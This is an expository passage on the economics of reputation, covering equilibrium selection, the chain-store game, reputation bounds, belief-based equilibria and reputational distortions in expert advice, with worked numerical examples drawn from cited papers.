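In the example, we can reject the cutoff of 0.13 because it is unstable, and D1 rules out the equilibrium in which nobody acts. That still leaves two equilibria, one in which 41% of people act and one in which everyone does.

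Mazyaki and van der Weele focus on equilibria in which some people comply and others do not. They cite a 2015 paper by Adriani and Sonderegger for the view that forward induction favours these equilibria over full compliance. Forward induction treats an unexpected action as a deliberate choice by someone who expects to gain from it. In the example, every person does better privately when 41% act than when everyone does. Someone with a value of 0 gets 1.54 instead of 0.1, and someone with a value of 1 gets 1.77 instead of 1.1. The public might therefore interpret an unexpected refusal as a sign that the person expects others to abstain too, and judge her less harshly. But this argument works only if people interpret refusals this way, and a community with an established norm may not.

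Another approach is to rule out multiple equilibria by assumption. In *Laws and Norms*, Bénabou and Tirole restrict λ so that the left side of the cutoff equation always rises, which requires λ < 3/2 for the density 2v. Mazyaki and van der Weele also assume a unique equilibrium when they calculate the best mix of payments and publicity. This gives definite policy advice, but it excludes the cases in which a small or temporary policy could have the largest effect.

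In *Conformity Traps and the Formation of Independent Judgment* (Galindo-Silva, 2026), members of a group decide whether to keep up the habit of questioning its routines. Observers cannot tell whether a question comes from diligence or hostility. They tend to assume diligence when questions are common and hostility when they are rare, so a questioning culture and a conformist one can both be stable, with an unstable equilibrium between them. The paper does not select among these equilibria.

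Members can reconsider their habits only from time to time, and they look ahead when they do. Whether the group escapes conformity therefore depends on how many members already question routines and on what members expect others to do. If too few question routines, the group cannot escape, and if enough do, it always escapes. In between, there may be a range where the group escapes only if its members expect it to. Protecting dissenters can immediately encourage people who have kept up their independent judgment to act on it, but the number of such people grows only as fast as members reconsider their habits.

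How long a policy lasts also matters in the good-deed example. A subsidy of 0.08 lowers the cost from 1.9 to 1.82, and at that cost the only equilibrium is for everyone to act. But if the public starts from a cutoff of 0.77 and updates its conjecture as in the earlier table, the subsidy must last more than thirty rounds for participation to keep rising to 100% after it ends. With a subsidy of 0.2, five rounds are enough.

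## What changes when the agent is judged repeatedly?

In a one-shot game, the modeller assumes a reputation weight λ. When the public judges the agent repeatedly, she values her reputation for what it will bring her later, which depends on how everyone will behave then. The modeller therefore has to solve for the value of a reputation together with the players' strategies and beliefs. The chain-store game illustrates this.

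### The last two markets

An incumbent store faces a different potential entrant in each market. The entrant earns 0.5 if the incumbent admits it, loses 0.5 if the incumbent fights, and gets 0 if it stays out. A tough incumbent is a commitment type that always fights. A weak one loses 1 by fighting, gets 0 by admitting, and gets 2 if the entrant stays out. Entrants see what happened in earlier markets. With two markets left, they believe the incumbent is tough with probability 0.2, and this probability is its reputation.

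In the last market, a weak incumbent has no later entrants to deter, so it admits any entrant. The last entrant therefore enters if the incumbent's reputation is below 0.5, stays out if it is above 0.5, and is indifferent at exactly 0.5.

Now suppose that an entrant has come into the market before that. If the incumbent admits it, everyone learns that the incumbent is weak, the last entrant also enters, and the incumbent gets 0 in total. If a weak incumbent fights with probability q, its reputation after a fight is

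0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8q).

| Probability that a weak incumbent fights | Reputation after a fight | Last entrant | Weak incumbent's total from fighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Stays out | −1 + 2 = 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.71 | Stays out | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | Indifferent | Between −1 and 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | Enters | −1 |
| 1 | 0.2 | Enters | −1 |

If entrants expect a weak incumbent to fight less than a quarter of the time, a fight improves its reputation so much that the incumbent should always fight. If they expect it to fight more often than that, a fight improves its reputation too little, and the incumbent should never fight. The only probability consistent with the entrants' expectations is 0.25, at which a fight raises the incumbent's reputation to exactly 0.5.

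A weak incumbent will randomise only if fighting also brings it 0 on average. Since a fight costs 1 and keeping the last entrant out is worth 2, the last entrant must stay out half the time, which it is willing to do because it is indifferent between entering and staying out. The second-to-last entrant expects a fight with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4. It enters because it expects to earn 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1.

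### Why a small doubt deters entry for a long time

The same reasoning applies at each earlier stage. If a weak incumbent's reputation is below the next entrant's cutoff, it fights with the probability at which a fight raises its reputation exactly to that cutoff. If its reputation is at or above the cutoff, it always fights. Each entrant stays out if a fight is more likely than not, so its cutoff is half the next entrant's.

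| Markets left, including this one | Entrant stays out if reputation is above | What happens at a reputation of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | Entry, and a weak incumbent admits the entrant |
| 2 | 0.25 | Entry, and a weak incumbent fights with probability 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.125 | No entry, because a weak incumbent would fight with probability 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | No entry, because a weak incumbent would certainly fight |

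With 100 markets and an initial reputation of 0.2, the first 98 entrants stay out. If the initial reputation is 0.001, entry can occur only in the last nine markets. But if entrants are certain that the incumbent is weak, all 100 enter, as in Selten's argument. A tiny doubt has a large effect because the incumbent has many future markets to protect early in the game.

### When entrants also receive news

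Entrants may learn about an incumbent from its accounts or former employees as well as from its price wars. Dilmé and Kolb (2026), in *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals*, add a noisy public signal of the incumbent's type at the end of every period. They show that each entrant still has a unique cutoff, which is lower earlier in the game. But entrants may now keep entering no matter how long the game is.

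In the original game, the incumbent's reputation stays the same until somebody enters. With news, a weak incumbent's reputation tends to fall even if nobody enters. Suppose its reputation is very low, and it fights just often enough for a fight to raise its reputation to the level at which it would always fight. With the payoffs above, this level is about twice the current entrant's cutoff. After a fight, entrants stay out until bad news has roughly halved the odds that the incumbent is tough. Fighting is worthwhile only if it keeps entrants out of enough markets before that happens.

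Dilmé and Kolb prove that, as the game gets longer, entry disappears from the early markets if the cost of a fight is at or below a threshold. For a very patient incumbent, this threshold approaches the value of one quiet market multiplied by the expected number of quiet markets that a fight brings. Above the threshold, an incumbent with a low enough initial reputation faces entry from the start. If that incumbent is weak, entry occurs in almost every market of a very long game. Greater patience makes permanent deterrence more valuable, but it cannot always prevent this entry, because news keeps arriving and the threshold therefore remains finite.

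Full deterrence depends on how informative the news is. Suppose the signal is normally distributed with mean 1 for a tough incumbent and 0 for a weak one. With the payoffs above, Dilmé and Kolb's conditions guarantee full deterrence for a sufficiently patient incumbent if the standard deviation is at least about 1.04, and rule it out if the standard deviation is 0.44 or less. Between these values, the outcome depends on how far past the critical level a single piece of bad news tends to push the incumbent's reputation.

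News can also help the incumbent. A very noisy signal reveals little about the incumbent's type but still moves its reputation at random, so a reputation just below an entrant's cutoff may rise above it.

### What a patient agent can secure

Some results about long games can be proved without fully solving the game. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine proved in 1989 and 1992 that a patient long-lived player who faces a sequence of short-lived ones can secure almost the payoff he would get by publicly committing to his best action. This holds if there is some chance, however small, that he is a commitment type who always takes that action.

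Dalkıran and Yüksel (2016), in *Stochastic Control Approach to Reputation Games*, illustrate the argument with a firm that chooses high or low effort while each consumer chooses an expensive or a cheap product. The firm's payoffs are:

| | Consumer buys the expensive product | Consumer buys the cheap product |
|---|---|---|
| High effort | 2 | 0 |
| Low effort | 3 | 1 |

Consumers prefer the expensive product only if high effort is at least as likely as low effort. In a single period, the firm chooses low effort, so the consumer buys the cheap product and the firm gets a payoff of 1.

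Now suppose that the firm is an honourable type, which always chooses high effort, with probability 0.01, and that consumers see the effort in all earlier periods. A strategic firm can copy the honourable type. A consumer buys the cheap product only if he thinks the probability of high effort is at most 1/2. If the firm then chooses high effort, Bayes' rule divides its reputation by that probability, so its reputation at least doubles. Six doublings raise it from 0.01 to 0.64, after which consumers buy the expensive product. A firm that copies the honourable type therefore sells the cheap product in at most six periods. With a discount factor of 0.99, its average payoff is at least 0.99⁶ × 2, or about 1.88.

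This is true in every equilibrium, because the firm can copy the honourable type whatever consumers expect of it. A strategic firm's equilibrium payoff is therefore at least 1.88.

Fudenberg and Levine's bound also applies when short-lived players see only noisy signals of past actions. But Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson showed in 2004 that, with such signals, a reputation for an action cannot last for ever if the player would not take that action in an equilibrium where everybody knew his type. If consumers remained unsure about the firm indefinitely, a strategic firm would have to behave almost exactly like an honourable one, since otherwise consumers would eventually detect the difference from its record. They would then expect high effort whatever the latest signals suggested, so the firm would do better by reducing its effort.

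The two results are compatible because the bound applies to the payoff the player expects at the start. A patient firm can profit from its reputation for a long time before losing it, and losses in the distant future have little effect on that payoff.

As Kartik and colleagues note, reputations can last in models where long-lived players compete, their types change over time, or short-lived players have limited memories. In their own model, voters can also replace an incumbent politician, and opportunists, unlike good politicians, may shirk. If effort is easy enough, performance is informative and politicians are patient enough, even opportunists always work in some equilibrium, but shirking never ends in others. If incentives are too weak for the first kind of equilibrium, every equilibrium leads to permanent effort, because voters eventually replace every opportunist they elect and end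 up keeping a good politician for ever. Weak incentives therefore guarantee a better long-run outcome than strong ones do, though there may be a lot of shirking first.

### Can the current belief replace the history?

A strategy in a long game can depend on everything that has happened so far, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with time. Strategies are much simpler in a Markov, or belief-based, equilibrium, where players act only on the current public belief and their own private information. In the chain-store game, the incumbent's reputation and the number of markets left were enough to summarize the history.

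Restricting attention to such equilibria can exclude others in which the firm works. Suppose that everybody knows the firm in the previous example is strategic. The public belief never changes, so consumers who respond only to that belief cannot punish low effort. But if they respond to the history, they can buy the expensive product until the firm shirks and the cheap one in every period after that. The firm then gets 2 in every period by working, or 3 once and 1 in every later period by shirking. It works if its discount factor is at least 1/2.

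Dalkıran and Yüksel study a model in which a strategic type faces short-lived players and observes all the signals that they do. Under mild assumptions, restricting attention to Markov equilibria does not change the set of perfect Bayesian equilibrium payoffs in this model.

Long games are hard to solve because we normally work backwards from the last period, but beliefs develop forwards. The best action in the last period depends on the public's belief at that point, which depends on earlier strategies, and those depend on what players expect to gain in the last period.

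Nayyar, Gupta and colleagues (2012), in *Nash Equilibria for Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information*, identify games where this difficulty does not arise. Their key assumption is that the belief based on public information does not depend on players' past strategies. Suppose two firms privately estimate demand each day, and each publishes its estimate and its action the next day. Each firm can then read the other's old estimate directly and does not have to infer it from behaviour. If the estimates were published a day later than the actions, yesterday's action could still reveal something about an unpublished estimate, and the assumption would fail.

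If the assumption holds, the rule for updating beliefs is fixed in advance, like the pass rates of the written examination in our earlier comparison. We can then solve an ordinary one-period game for each possible belief in the last period. The resulting payoffs give the value of each belief at the end of the previous period, and we use these values to solve that period in the same way.

Reputation games violate this assumption. For games where players have independent private types and see each other's actions, Vasal, Sinha and Anastasopoulos (2015), in *A systematic process for evaluating structured perfect Bayesian equilibria*, still work backwards, but solve a fixed-point problem at every possible belief. Let π be the current belief, γ the strategy for the current period, F(π, γ, a) the belief that Bayes' rule gives after action a, and V the value of that belief to the player in later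 periods. For each π, they look for a γ whose actions maximise the expected value of

current payoff + V(F(π, γ, a)).

The strategy γ appears inside F because the public uses it to interpret the action. A player considering a secret deviation therefore varies a but holds the γ inside F fixed. Each period is thus a one-shot reputation game in which V replaces λμ(a). V can also depend on the player's type, and types may change between periods.

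This backward pass gives a strategy for every belief, including beliefs that will never arise. A forward pass then starts from the prior, looks up the strategy for it, uses Bayes' rule to update the belief from the observed actions, and repeats with the new belief. Vasal and colleagues prove that the result is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, so no player can gain by deviating, even to a strategy that uses the full history. This method can find every belief-based equilibrium in their class of games.

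### A two-period example

Vasal and colleagues apply the method to two players who may each contribute to a public good in each of two periods. In any period, both players get 1 if at least one contributes. Contributing costs a low-cost player 0.2 and a high-cost player 1.2. Each player has a high cost with probability 0.1 and knows only her own cost. High-cost players do not contribute in the following equilibrium.

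In the first period, each low-cost player contributes with probability 0.74. Contributing proves that a player has a low cost, while not contributing raises the probability of a high cost from 0.1 to 0.3. The table shows the consequences for player 1 if she has a low cost.

| Who contributes in the first period | Probability that players 1 and 2 have high costs | What low-cost players do in the second period | Second-period payoff of a low-cost player 1 |
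|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.3, 0.3 | Both contribute | 0.8 |
| Only player 2 | 0.3, 0 | Only player 2 contributes | 1 |
| Only player 1 | 0, 0.3 | Only player 1 contributes | 0.8 |
| Both | 0, 0 | Each contributes with probability 0.8 | 0.8 |

If player 1 contributes at the start, she gets 0.8 in each period, or 1.6 in total. If she does not, there is a 2/3 chance that player 2 contributes, in which case player 1 gets 1 in each period. Otherwise she gets 0 and then 0.8. Her average is again 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 0.8 = 1.6, so she is willing to randomise. She has a reason to hide her low cost, because a player who has shown that she can afford to contribute may have to do so again. (There are also equilibria in which one player contributes in the first period whenever her cost is low and the other never does.)

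Vasal and colleagues also solve a version without a final period by dividing the possible beliefs into a grid. With a discount factor of 0.95, the players learn each other's costs within a few rounds from almost any starting belief, despite their incentive to hide them.

### Why the method can fail

The fixed-point problem at a given belief may have no solution. The one-shot existence proof assumes that payoffs are continuous in beliefs, but V depends on later behaviour and may jump. In the chain-store game, the value of a reputation to a weak incumbent jumps from 0 to 2 at a belief of 0.5, where the last entrant stops entering.

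Whether this prevents a solution depends on how the last entrant behaves when it is indifferent. If we start the backward pass by assuming that an indifferent entrant always enters, then a weak incumbent in the previous market should always fight if q is below 0.25 and never fight otherwise, so no value of q is consistent. Assuming that an indifferent entrant always stays out doesn't give a solution either. A solution is possible only if the indifferent entrant stays out exactly half the time, and we cannot know this until we have analyzed the previous market.

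One probability was enough there because the last entrant had to make only one action, fighting, exactly as attractive as its alternative. If two actions led to the same belief, the public might have to respond to them differently.

Tang and colleagues construct a game in which this happens. A number is −1 or 1 with equal probability. Alice sees it and multiplies it by −1 or by 1. Bob sees her choice but neither the original number nor the result, and chooses U or D. Alice gets

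- 2 if the result is 1 and Bob chooses U,
- 1 if the result is −1 and Bob chooses D,
- an extra c if she multiplied by 1, where c is between 0 and 1/3.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. If he believes that the result is 1 with probability b, he expects to lose 2b by choosing U and 1 − b by choosing D, apart from any extra c, which he can no longer affect. He is therefore indifferent between them when b = 1/3.

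In the only equilibrium, Alice makes the result 1 with probability 1/3, whatever the original number was. Bob's belief is then 1/3 after either choice, but he plays U with probability 1/3 + c if she multiplied by −1 and 1/3 − c if she multiplied by 1. For c = 0.1, these probabilities are 0.433 and 0.233, and Alice's expected payoffs are as follows.

| Original number | Alice multiplies by −1 | Alice multiplies by 1 |
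|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 × 0.433 = 0.867 | 0.1 + 0.767 = 0.867 |
| 1 | 0.567 | 0.1 + 2 × 0.233 = 0.567 |

Alice is indifferent in both cases, so she is willing to randomise. Being indifferent in both cases requires Bob to play U with different probabilities after her two choices, because a single probability would have to be 0.367 to make her indifferent when the original number is −1, and 0.3 when it is 1.

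No other equilibrium exists, because the game is zero-sum and Alice must choose the strategy that guarantees her the most. Her equilibrium strategy guarantees 2/3 + c/2, or about 0.717 for c = 0.1. Always multiplying by 1, for example, guarantees only 1/2 + c, or 0.6. Since Alice randomises whichever number she sees, Bob must make her indifferent in both cases, and these two conditions determine his two probabilities.

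A belief-based strategy would require Bob to behave the same way whenever his belief is the same, so this game has no belief-based equilibrium. It does have a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which Bob responds to Alice's choice itself as well as to what it reveals. Ouyang, Tavafoghi and Teneketzis conjectured in 2016 that belief-based equilibria always exist in the class of games they studied. Tang and co-authors refuted this with an example in 2023, and the game above shows the problem in two moves. Tang and co-authors leave open whether any other summary that depends on players' strategies would guarantee an equilibrium.

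The problem can disappear if Bob also sees a very imprecise measurement of the result before choosing. Let c = 0.1, and suppose the measurement is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.1 if the result is 1 and 0 if the result is −1. There is then an equilibrium in which Bob's belief before he sees the measurement is about 0.336 if Alice multiplied by −1 and 0.350 if she multiplied by 1. After seeing it, he plays U if his updated belief is below 1/3 and D if it is above, so he no longer has to remember which choice led to his belief. The small difference between his initial beliefs is enough to make him play U about 45% of the time when Alice multiplied by −1 and 23% when she multiplied by 1.

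The signals in Dilmé and Kolb's model have a similar effect. They can move a reputation by any amount, so after the first period an incumbent's reputation almost never lands exactly on an entrant's cutoff. How later entrants act when indifferent therefore does not matter, and the equilibrium outcome is unique except at one initial reputation.

### Continuous time

Noise has an even stronger effect when the public watches the agent continuously. In *Reputation in Continuous-Time Games* (Faingold and Sannikov, 2011), a large player such as a government or a firm faces a population of small players. They see a signal of its actions that is constantly disturbed by Brownian motion, a form of random noise that moves continuously but unpredictably. The large player is either strategic or a commitment type. Faingold and Sannikov give general conditions under which the sequential equilibrium is unique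 and behaviour depends on the history only through the small players' belief about the large player's type. They describe this equilibrium with ordinary differential equations.

In their model, when everybody knows that the large player is strategic, every equilibrium based on public information gives the same payoffs as repeating an equilibrium of the one-period game forever. The arrangement in which consumers reward a firm for never having shirked does not work here, because the noise swamps the effect of effort over a very short interval. A punishment harsh enough to deter shirking would fall almost as often on a firm that had worked. Once there is some chance that the firm is a commitment type, the signals also change its reputation, and this can motivate effort.

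Ekmekci and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for the investor and the startup that can inflate its reports. They consider equilibria in which both sides respond only to the investor's current belief, and show that there is exactly one. Faingold and Sannikov's analysis does not cover this case, because their small players do not plan ahead and the investor does.

The investor pulls out when the probability that the startup is a poor one exceeds a cutoff. A sufficiently impatient startup never inflates its reports, while a more patient one inflates them only when its reputation is neither very good nor very bad. In one numerical example, pulling out immediately would break even at a probability of 0.5, but the investor waits for more information and pulls out only above 0.565. The startup starts to inflate its reports when the probability reaches 0.195, inflates them most at 0.565, and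 gives up at 0.633.

The startup inflates its reports most at the investor's cutoff because a small change in her belief matters most there. She discounts the inflated reports, and inflation rises until they move her belief so little that the benefit of inflating further just equals the cost. Her response jumps at the cutoff, as the last entrant's does in the chain-store game, but the startup's incentives stay in balance because the amount she learns from the reports also changes. A struggling startup's expected performance can therefore rise just before the investor abandons it.

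This result depends partly on noise, which allows both types to produce any sequence of reports, so no report is unexpected. It also depends partly on the investor being able to pull out only at random moments, when an opportunity arises. A startup with a very poor reputation may therefore survive for a while, so its choices in that time matter. If she could pull out instantly, a startup above the cutoff would expect to close at once, and its choice at that moment would have no consequences. The model would then need a further condition to make the equilibrium unique.

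The good startup has no choice to make in the original model. If it could freely choose how well its reports looked, the original equilibrium would still exist, but so would others, including one in which neither type tries to improve its reports and the investor ignores them. Even in the original model, Ekmekci and colleagues prove uniqueness only among belief-based equilibria in which the startup's behaviour and both sides' payoffs vary smoothly enough with the belief.

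## Can concern for reputation make expert decisions worse?

Concern for reputation can make a patient firm work harder, but in the consultation example it led agents to refuse useful help. It can also distort how experts use information that only they have. An analyst may repeat what investors already expect, and an honest mechanic may refuse to replace a broken engine because dishonest mechanics replace so many.

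### Why an expert says what people expect

In *Reputational cheap talk*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) study an expert who receives a private signal about an uncertain state and then reports on it. More able experts receive more accurate signals. An evaluator hears the report, later learns the true state, and compares the two. The expert wants only to look able. She does not know how able she is, so her signal is her only private information.

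Suppose an analyst predicts whether a company will make a profit or a loss. Able analysts' signals are right 90% of the time and less able analysts' signals 60% of the time. The two types are equally common, so the average accuracy is 75%. If the evaluator thinks she reports her signal truthfully, his belief that she is able is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6 after a correct prediction and 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4) = 0.2 after a wrong one, so she wants her prediction to be correct.

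Now suppose everybody thinks at first that a profit is 80% likely, but her signal points to a loss. The probability of a profit is then still

0.8 × 0.25 / (0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.75) = 0.57.

If she predicts a profit, her expected reputation is 0.57 × 0.6 + 0.43 × 0.2 = 0.43. If she predicts a loss, it is 0.37. She therefore predicts a profit whatever her signal, so the evaluator was wrong to think she was truthful. In equilibrium, he learns nothing from her prediction.

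With two possible signals, truth-telling is an equilibrium only if the prior probability of the likelier state is no higher than the experts' average accuracy, which is 75% here. At a prior of 60%, an analyst whose signal points to a loss would predict a loss. (Two other equilibria exist at that prior. In one her predictions mean nothing, and in the other she reports an unfavourable signal only 57% of the time.)

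Truth-telling can survive in this case because the only possible lie is a large one, but an expert with a continuous signal can shade her report slightly. Telling the truth is then optimal only if a tiny change in her report brings no gain, whatever her signal. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that if the signal carries any information about ability, an arbitrarily small change in the prior and in the value she puts on reputation is enough to break this condition.

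In their main examples, the expert shades her report towards what the public already expects. Suppose everyone expects an economy to grow by 2%, her signal indicates 6%, and her best estimate after combining the two is 4%. An evaluator who believed she was reporting her raw signal would judge her by how close the report came to actual growth, so when beliefs are normally distributed, she does best to claim a signal of 4%.

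An evaluator who foresees this will not assume that the expert's report matches her signal. In equilibrium the expert can communicate only part of what she knows, for instance whether her signal was above or below 2%. Her reports are unbiased but less informative than her signal. If her payoff is linear in reputation, she gains nothing on average from this loss of information, because her average reputation equals the prior in any equilibrium.

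Truth-telling remains possible in two special cases. In one, the public has no prior expectation towards which the expert could shade her report. In the other, her signal is either exactly right or pure noise, so any other number she reported would have no chance of being exactly right.

### Why a worker overrides a better forecast

An expert who knows how able she is may have a reason to contradict the common view. When a profit is 80% likely, only an able analyst's signal is accurate enough to convince her that a loss is more likely. If every analyst predicted the outcome she thought more likely, predicting a loss would prove that an analyst was able, so less able analysts would want to predict one too.

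Weitzner's model has the same structure, with an algorithm's forecast in place of the prior. Each worker knows whether his skill is high or low, receives his own signal, and sees the algorithm's forecast of a binary outcome. The manager sees both the algorithm's and the worker's forecasts, and the outcome. Suppose the algorithm is right 80% of the time, high-skill workers' signals 90% and low-skill workers' signals 60%, and half of the workers have high skill. If low-skill workers always followed the algorithm and high-skill workers always followed their own signals, average accuracy would be 85%.

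As we saw earlier, this cannot be an equilibrium, because every override would then prove skill. In the only informative equilibrium, high-skill workers always report their own signals. Low-skill workers whose signals contradict the algorithm follow it with some probability f. The manager's belief that a worker has high skill is then:

| Worker's forecast and outcome | Belief | Value at f = 0.45 |
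|---|---|---|
| Overrides, algorithm wrong | 0.9 / [0.9 + 0.6(1 − f)] | 0.73 |
| Overrides, algorithm right | 0.1 / [0.1 + 0.4(1 − f)] | 0.31 |
| Follows, algorithm wrong | 0.1 / [0.5 + 0.6f] | 0.13 |
| Follows, algorithm right | 0.9 / [1.5 + 0.4f] | 0.54 |

A low-skill worker who disagrees with the algorithm thinks that he is right with probability

r = 0.2 × 0.6 / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 0.27.

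He is willing to randomise only if overriding and following give him the same expected reputation:

r × μ(override, wrong) + (1 − r) × μ(override, right) = r × μ(follow, wrong) + (1 − r) × μ(follow, right),

where "wrong" and "right" refer to the algorithm. As f rises, the left side rises and the right side falls, so there is only one solution, at about f = 0.45. Low-skill workers therefore override the algorithm in 55% of disagreements. The average accuracy is 79.5%, so the firm would do slightly better to ignore its workers and use the algorithm alone. In Weitzner's own example, the algorithm is right 60% of the time, but workers who can see its forecast are right only 58.5% of the time.

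If the algorithm were right only 70% of the time, f would fall to about 0.22. A less accurate algorithm makes a low-skill worker more confident that his own signal is right, so overriding it is less risky for him. Weitzner suggests another reason, that high-skill workers then disagree with the algorithm more often, which makes overrides more impressive. But once the manager knows the outcome, his beliefs do not depend on the algorithm's accuracy, as the table shows, so the whole effect comes from the change in r.

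The firm could show workers the algorithm's forecast only after they report. They would then report their signals honestly, because both outcomes are equally likely beforehand and neither forecast makes a worker look more skilled. But low-skill workers could no longer use the algorithm, and the average accuracy of workers' forecasts would fall to 75%. A long-term wage that did not depend on performance would remove the motive to look skilled, though Weitzner warns that it might attract only low-skill workers.

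### Why an honest adviser avoids giving the right advice

Experts may also want to look unbiased. *Political Correctness* (Morris 2001) begins with a social scientist who is not racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a poor remedy for racism. If she says so, listeners will think it more likely that she is racist, and will discount her advice on other questions. She may therefore recommend a policy she thinks is wrong, even if she cares only about good policy.

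One of his applications concerns a financial adviser. An asset is good or bad with equal probability, and the adviser receives a signal that is right 75% of the time. An honest adviser wants what the investor wants, while a biased one wants him to invest as much as possible. The investor hears the adviser's report, decides how much to invest, and then learns whether the asset was good. The same adviser later advises him on a second asset.

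Suppose half of all advisers are honest and report their signals, and biased advisers always say "good". The investor's belief that the adviser is honest then changes from 0.5 to:

| Report | Asset turns out good | Asset turns out bad |
|---|---|---|
| "Good" | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| "Bad" | 1 | 1 |

Biased advisers report "good" more often than honest ones, so that report lowers an adviser's reputation even when it proves correct, while a report of "bad" raises her reputation even when it proves wrong. An honest adviser with a favourable signal must therefore choose between helping the investor now and keeping her influence over his next decision.

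In this example, if the two decisions matter equally to a biased adviser, an honest adviser still tells the truth unless the second decision matters to her about 12 times as much as the first. But Morris shows that if the second decision matters enough to her, the first report conveys no information in any equilibrium.

The breakdown reinforces itself. When honest advisers with favourable signals start to say "bad", that report becomes less informative and the investor reacts to it less, so saying it falsely does less harm. A growing share of "good" reports then comes from biased advisers, so saying "good" damages an adviser's reputation more. Eventually even biased advisers have no reason to say it. Morris points out that this is certain only when the current decision is relatively unimportant.

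Reputation also has benefits in this model. It may lead biased advisers to report some unfavourable signals truthfully, and it helps the investor learn whom to trust. Depending on the model's parameter values, the investor could be better or worse off if he could not use the first report to judge the adviser.

### How a market can break down

The harm can be greater if customers are free to stay away. In *Bad Reputation*, Ely and Välimäki (2003) construct a model in which concern for reputation destroys all the gains from trade. In *Reputation in Markets*, Wolitzky (2024) explains the model using the example of a mechanic who may serve a different motorist in each period.

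Every car needs either a tune-up or a new engine, with equal probability, and only the mechanic can tell which. The right repair is worth 1 to the motorist, the wrong one is worth −2, and staying away is worth 0. An honest mechanic has the same payoffs as his customers, but a bad one always replaces the engine. Later motorists see which repairs he has made but never learn which ones the cars needed.

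Suppose 1% of mechanics are bad, and that honest ones always make the right repair. An honest mechanic replaces half of all engines and a bad one replaces them all, so each replacement doubles the odds that the mechanic is bad. A motorist is willing to hire him if the probability that he is bad is at most 2/3. That probability is 56% after seven replacements in a row and 72% after eight.

Now consider an honest mechanic who has replaced seven engines in a row and whose next car really does need a new one. If he replaces it, he gets 1 now but nobody will hire him again. If he does a tune-up instead, he loses 2 but proves that he is honest, because a bad mechanic never does tune-ups. Suppose motorists always hire a mechanic they know to be honest. He will then get 1 in every later period, so with a discount factor of δ he prefers the tune-up if

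−2 + δ/(1 − δ) > 1, which means δ > 3/4.

A patient honest mechanic would therefore do a tune-up whatever the car needed, while a bad one would always replace the engine. Either would be wrong half the time, and the motorist would lose 1/2 on average. The motorist foresees this and stays away.

But this means the mechanic loses his business after seven replacements, not eight. The same argument then applies to a mechanic who has replaced six engines, then five, and so on back to the first customer. Nobody ever hires a mechanic, although 99% of them are honest and would prefer to make the right repair.

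This conclusion assumes that motorists always hire a mechanic they know to be honest. Without that assumption, some trade is possible, but the honest mechanic's average payoff still approaches zero as he becomes more patient.

In the previous section, a patient firm could secure a good payoff by copying an honourable type, however rare that type was. This does not work for the mechanic, because motorists cannot tell whether a repair was the right one, and they see no repairs at all while they stay away. In this example, motorists would always hire if more than a third of mechanics made the right repair regardless of the effect on their reputations. But Wolitzky reports that when such mechanics and bad ones are both rare, the bad ones must be far rarer to prevent the breakdown.

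Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2008), in *When is reputation bad?*, identify two features behind this kind of failure. Customers can choose not to participate, and every action that would make them want to participate may look like a sign of a bad type. Ely and Välimäki also show that the losses are avoidable if all parties have long-run objectives. For instance, a motorist who expected to return many times could gain from hiring a mechanic to find out whether the mechanic was honest.

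### Why a good reputation may encourage caution

An expert may also avoid a risky recommendation because its failure would be visible. In *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (Lukyanov and Vlasova, 2025), an expert has private evidence about a risky option and recommends either that option or a safe one. The public learns whether the risky option works only if somebody tries it, and safe advice is assumed to leave the expert's reputation unchanged.

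Let S be her reputational gain from a success, F her reputational loss from a failure, and b any bonus for success. If she thinks the risky option will succeed with probability p, she recommends it when p(S + b) is at least (1 − p)F, which means

p ≥ F / (S + b + F).

Suppose a success would raise an expert's reputation from 0.5 to 0.6 and a failure would lower it to 0.3. Without a bonus, she recommends the risky option only if its chance of success is at least 67%. If her reputation were 0.9, a success might raise it to 0.93 and a failure might lower it to 0.75, so she would need a chance of success of at least 83%. A bonus for success worth 0.12 would lower that threshold to 50%.

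The threshold rises with reputation if the loss from failure grows relative to the gain from success, as it does in these figures. Lukyanov and Vlasova therefore predict that senior experts will propose risky options less often than juniors but succeed more often when they do. If the gain from success grew fast enough with reputation, the prediction would reverse.

In the model, organisations also follow risky advice more often when it comes from experts with better reputations. This does not explain the experts' caution, because the probability of the advice being followed cancels out of their threshold for proposing a risky project. A stricter committee would approve fewer risky projects, so people would learn less from them, but experts would propose just as many.

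The argument's weakness is that it takes S and F as given, although they depend on the threshold. If safe advice leaves reputation unchanged, correct beliefs require that risky advice also leave it unchanged on average. But an expert at the threshold has a lower chance of success than anyone else who recommends the risky option, so she expects risky advice to lower her reputation and prefers to give safe advice. If there is no bonus and her payoff is linear in reputation, no such threshold can be an equilibrium. Something else must make risky advice attractive, such as a bonus or a loss of reputation from safe advice.

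### When a failed project improves the adviser's reputation

A failure can also count in an adviser's favour. In *Reputation without a Control Group* (Lashkery and Lukyanov, 2026), an adviser gives projects to a series of workers and warns each one that the usual methods may not be enough. No one, including the adviser, knows how good her judgement is. Her warnings are right 75% of the time if she is able and 60% if she is less able.

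A worker can use the standard method, which fails exactly when the adviser's warning is right, or a more expensive intensive method that always works. The adviser's reputation rises if the standard method fails (from 0.31 to 0.36 in the example) and falls if it succeeds (to 0.22). The success of the intensive method is no evidence about the warning, because nobody knows whether the standard method would have worked. The only evidence then comes from an outside review, which has a 1% chance of happening on each project.

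The adviser's payoff is concave in her reputation, so she dislikes tests that could raise or lower it. In the equilibrium that Lashkery and Lukyanov construct, she avoids the next test by withholding a worthwhile project. Workers learn the standard method easily by watching their predecessors use it. Once the adviser's reputation has risen to 0.36, a worker who had learned the standard method this way would still use it, but one who had not would choose the intensive method, which hides whether she was right. After she withholds one project, the next worker has had nobody to watch, so he chooses the intensive method when she resumes her recommendations.

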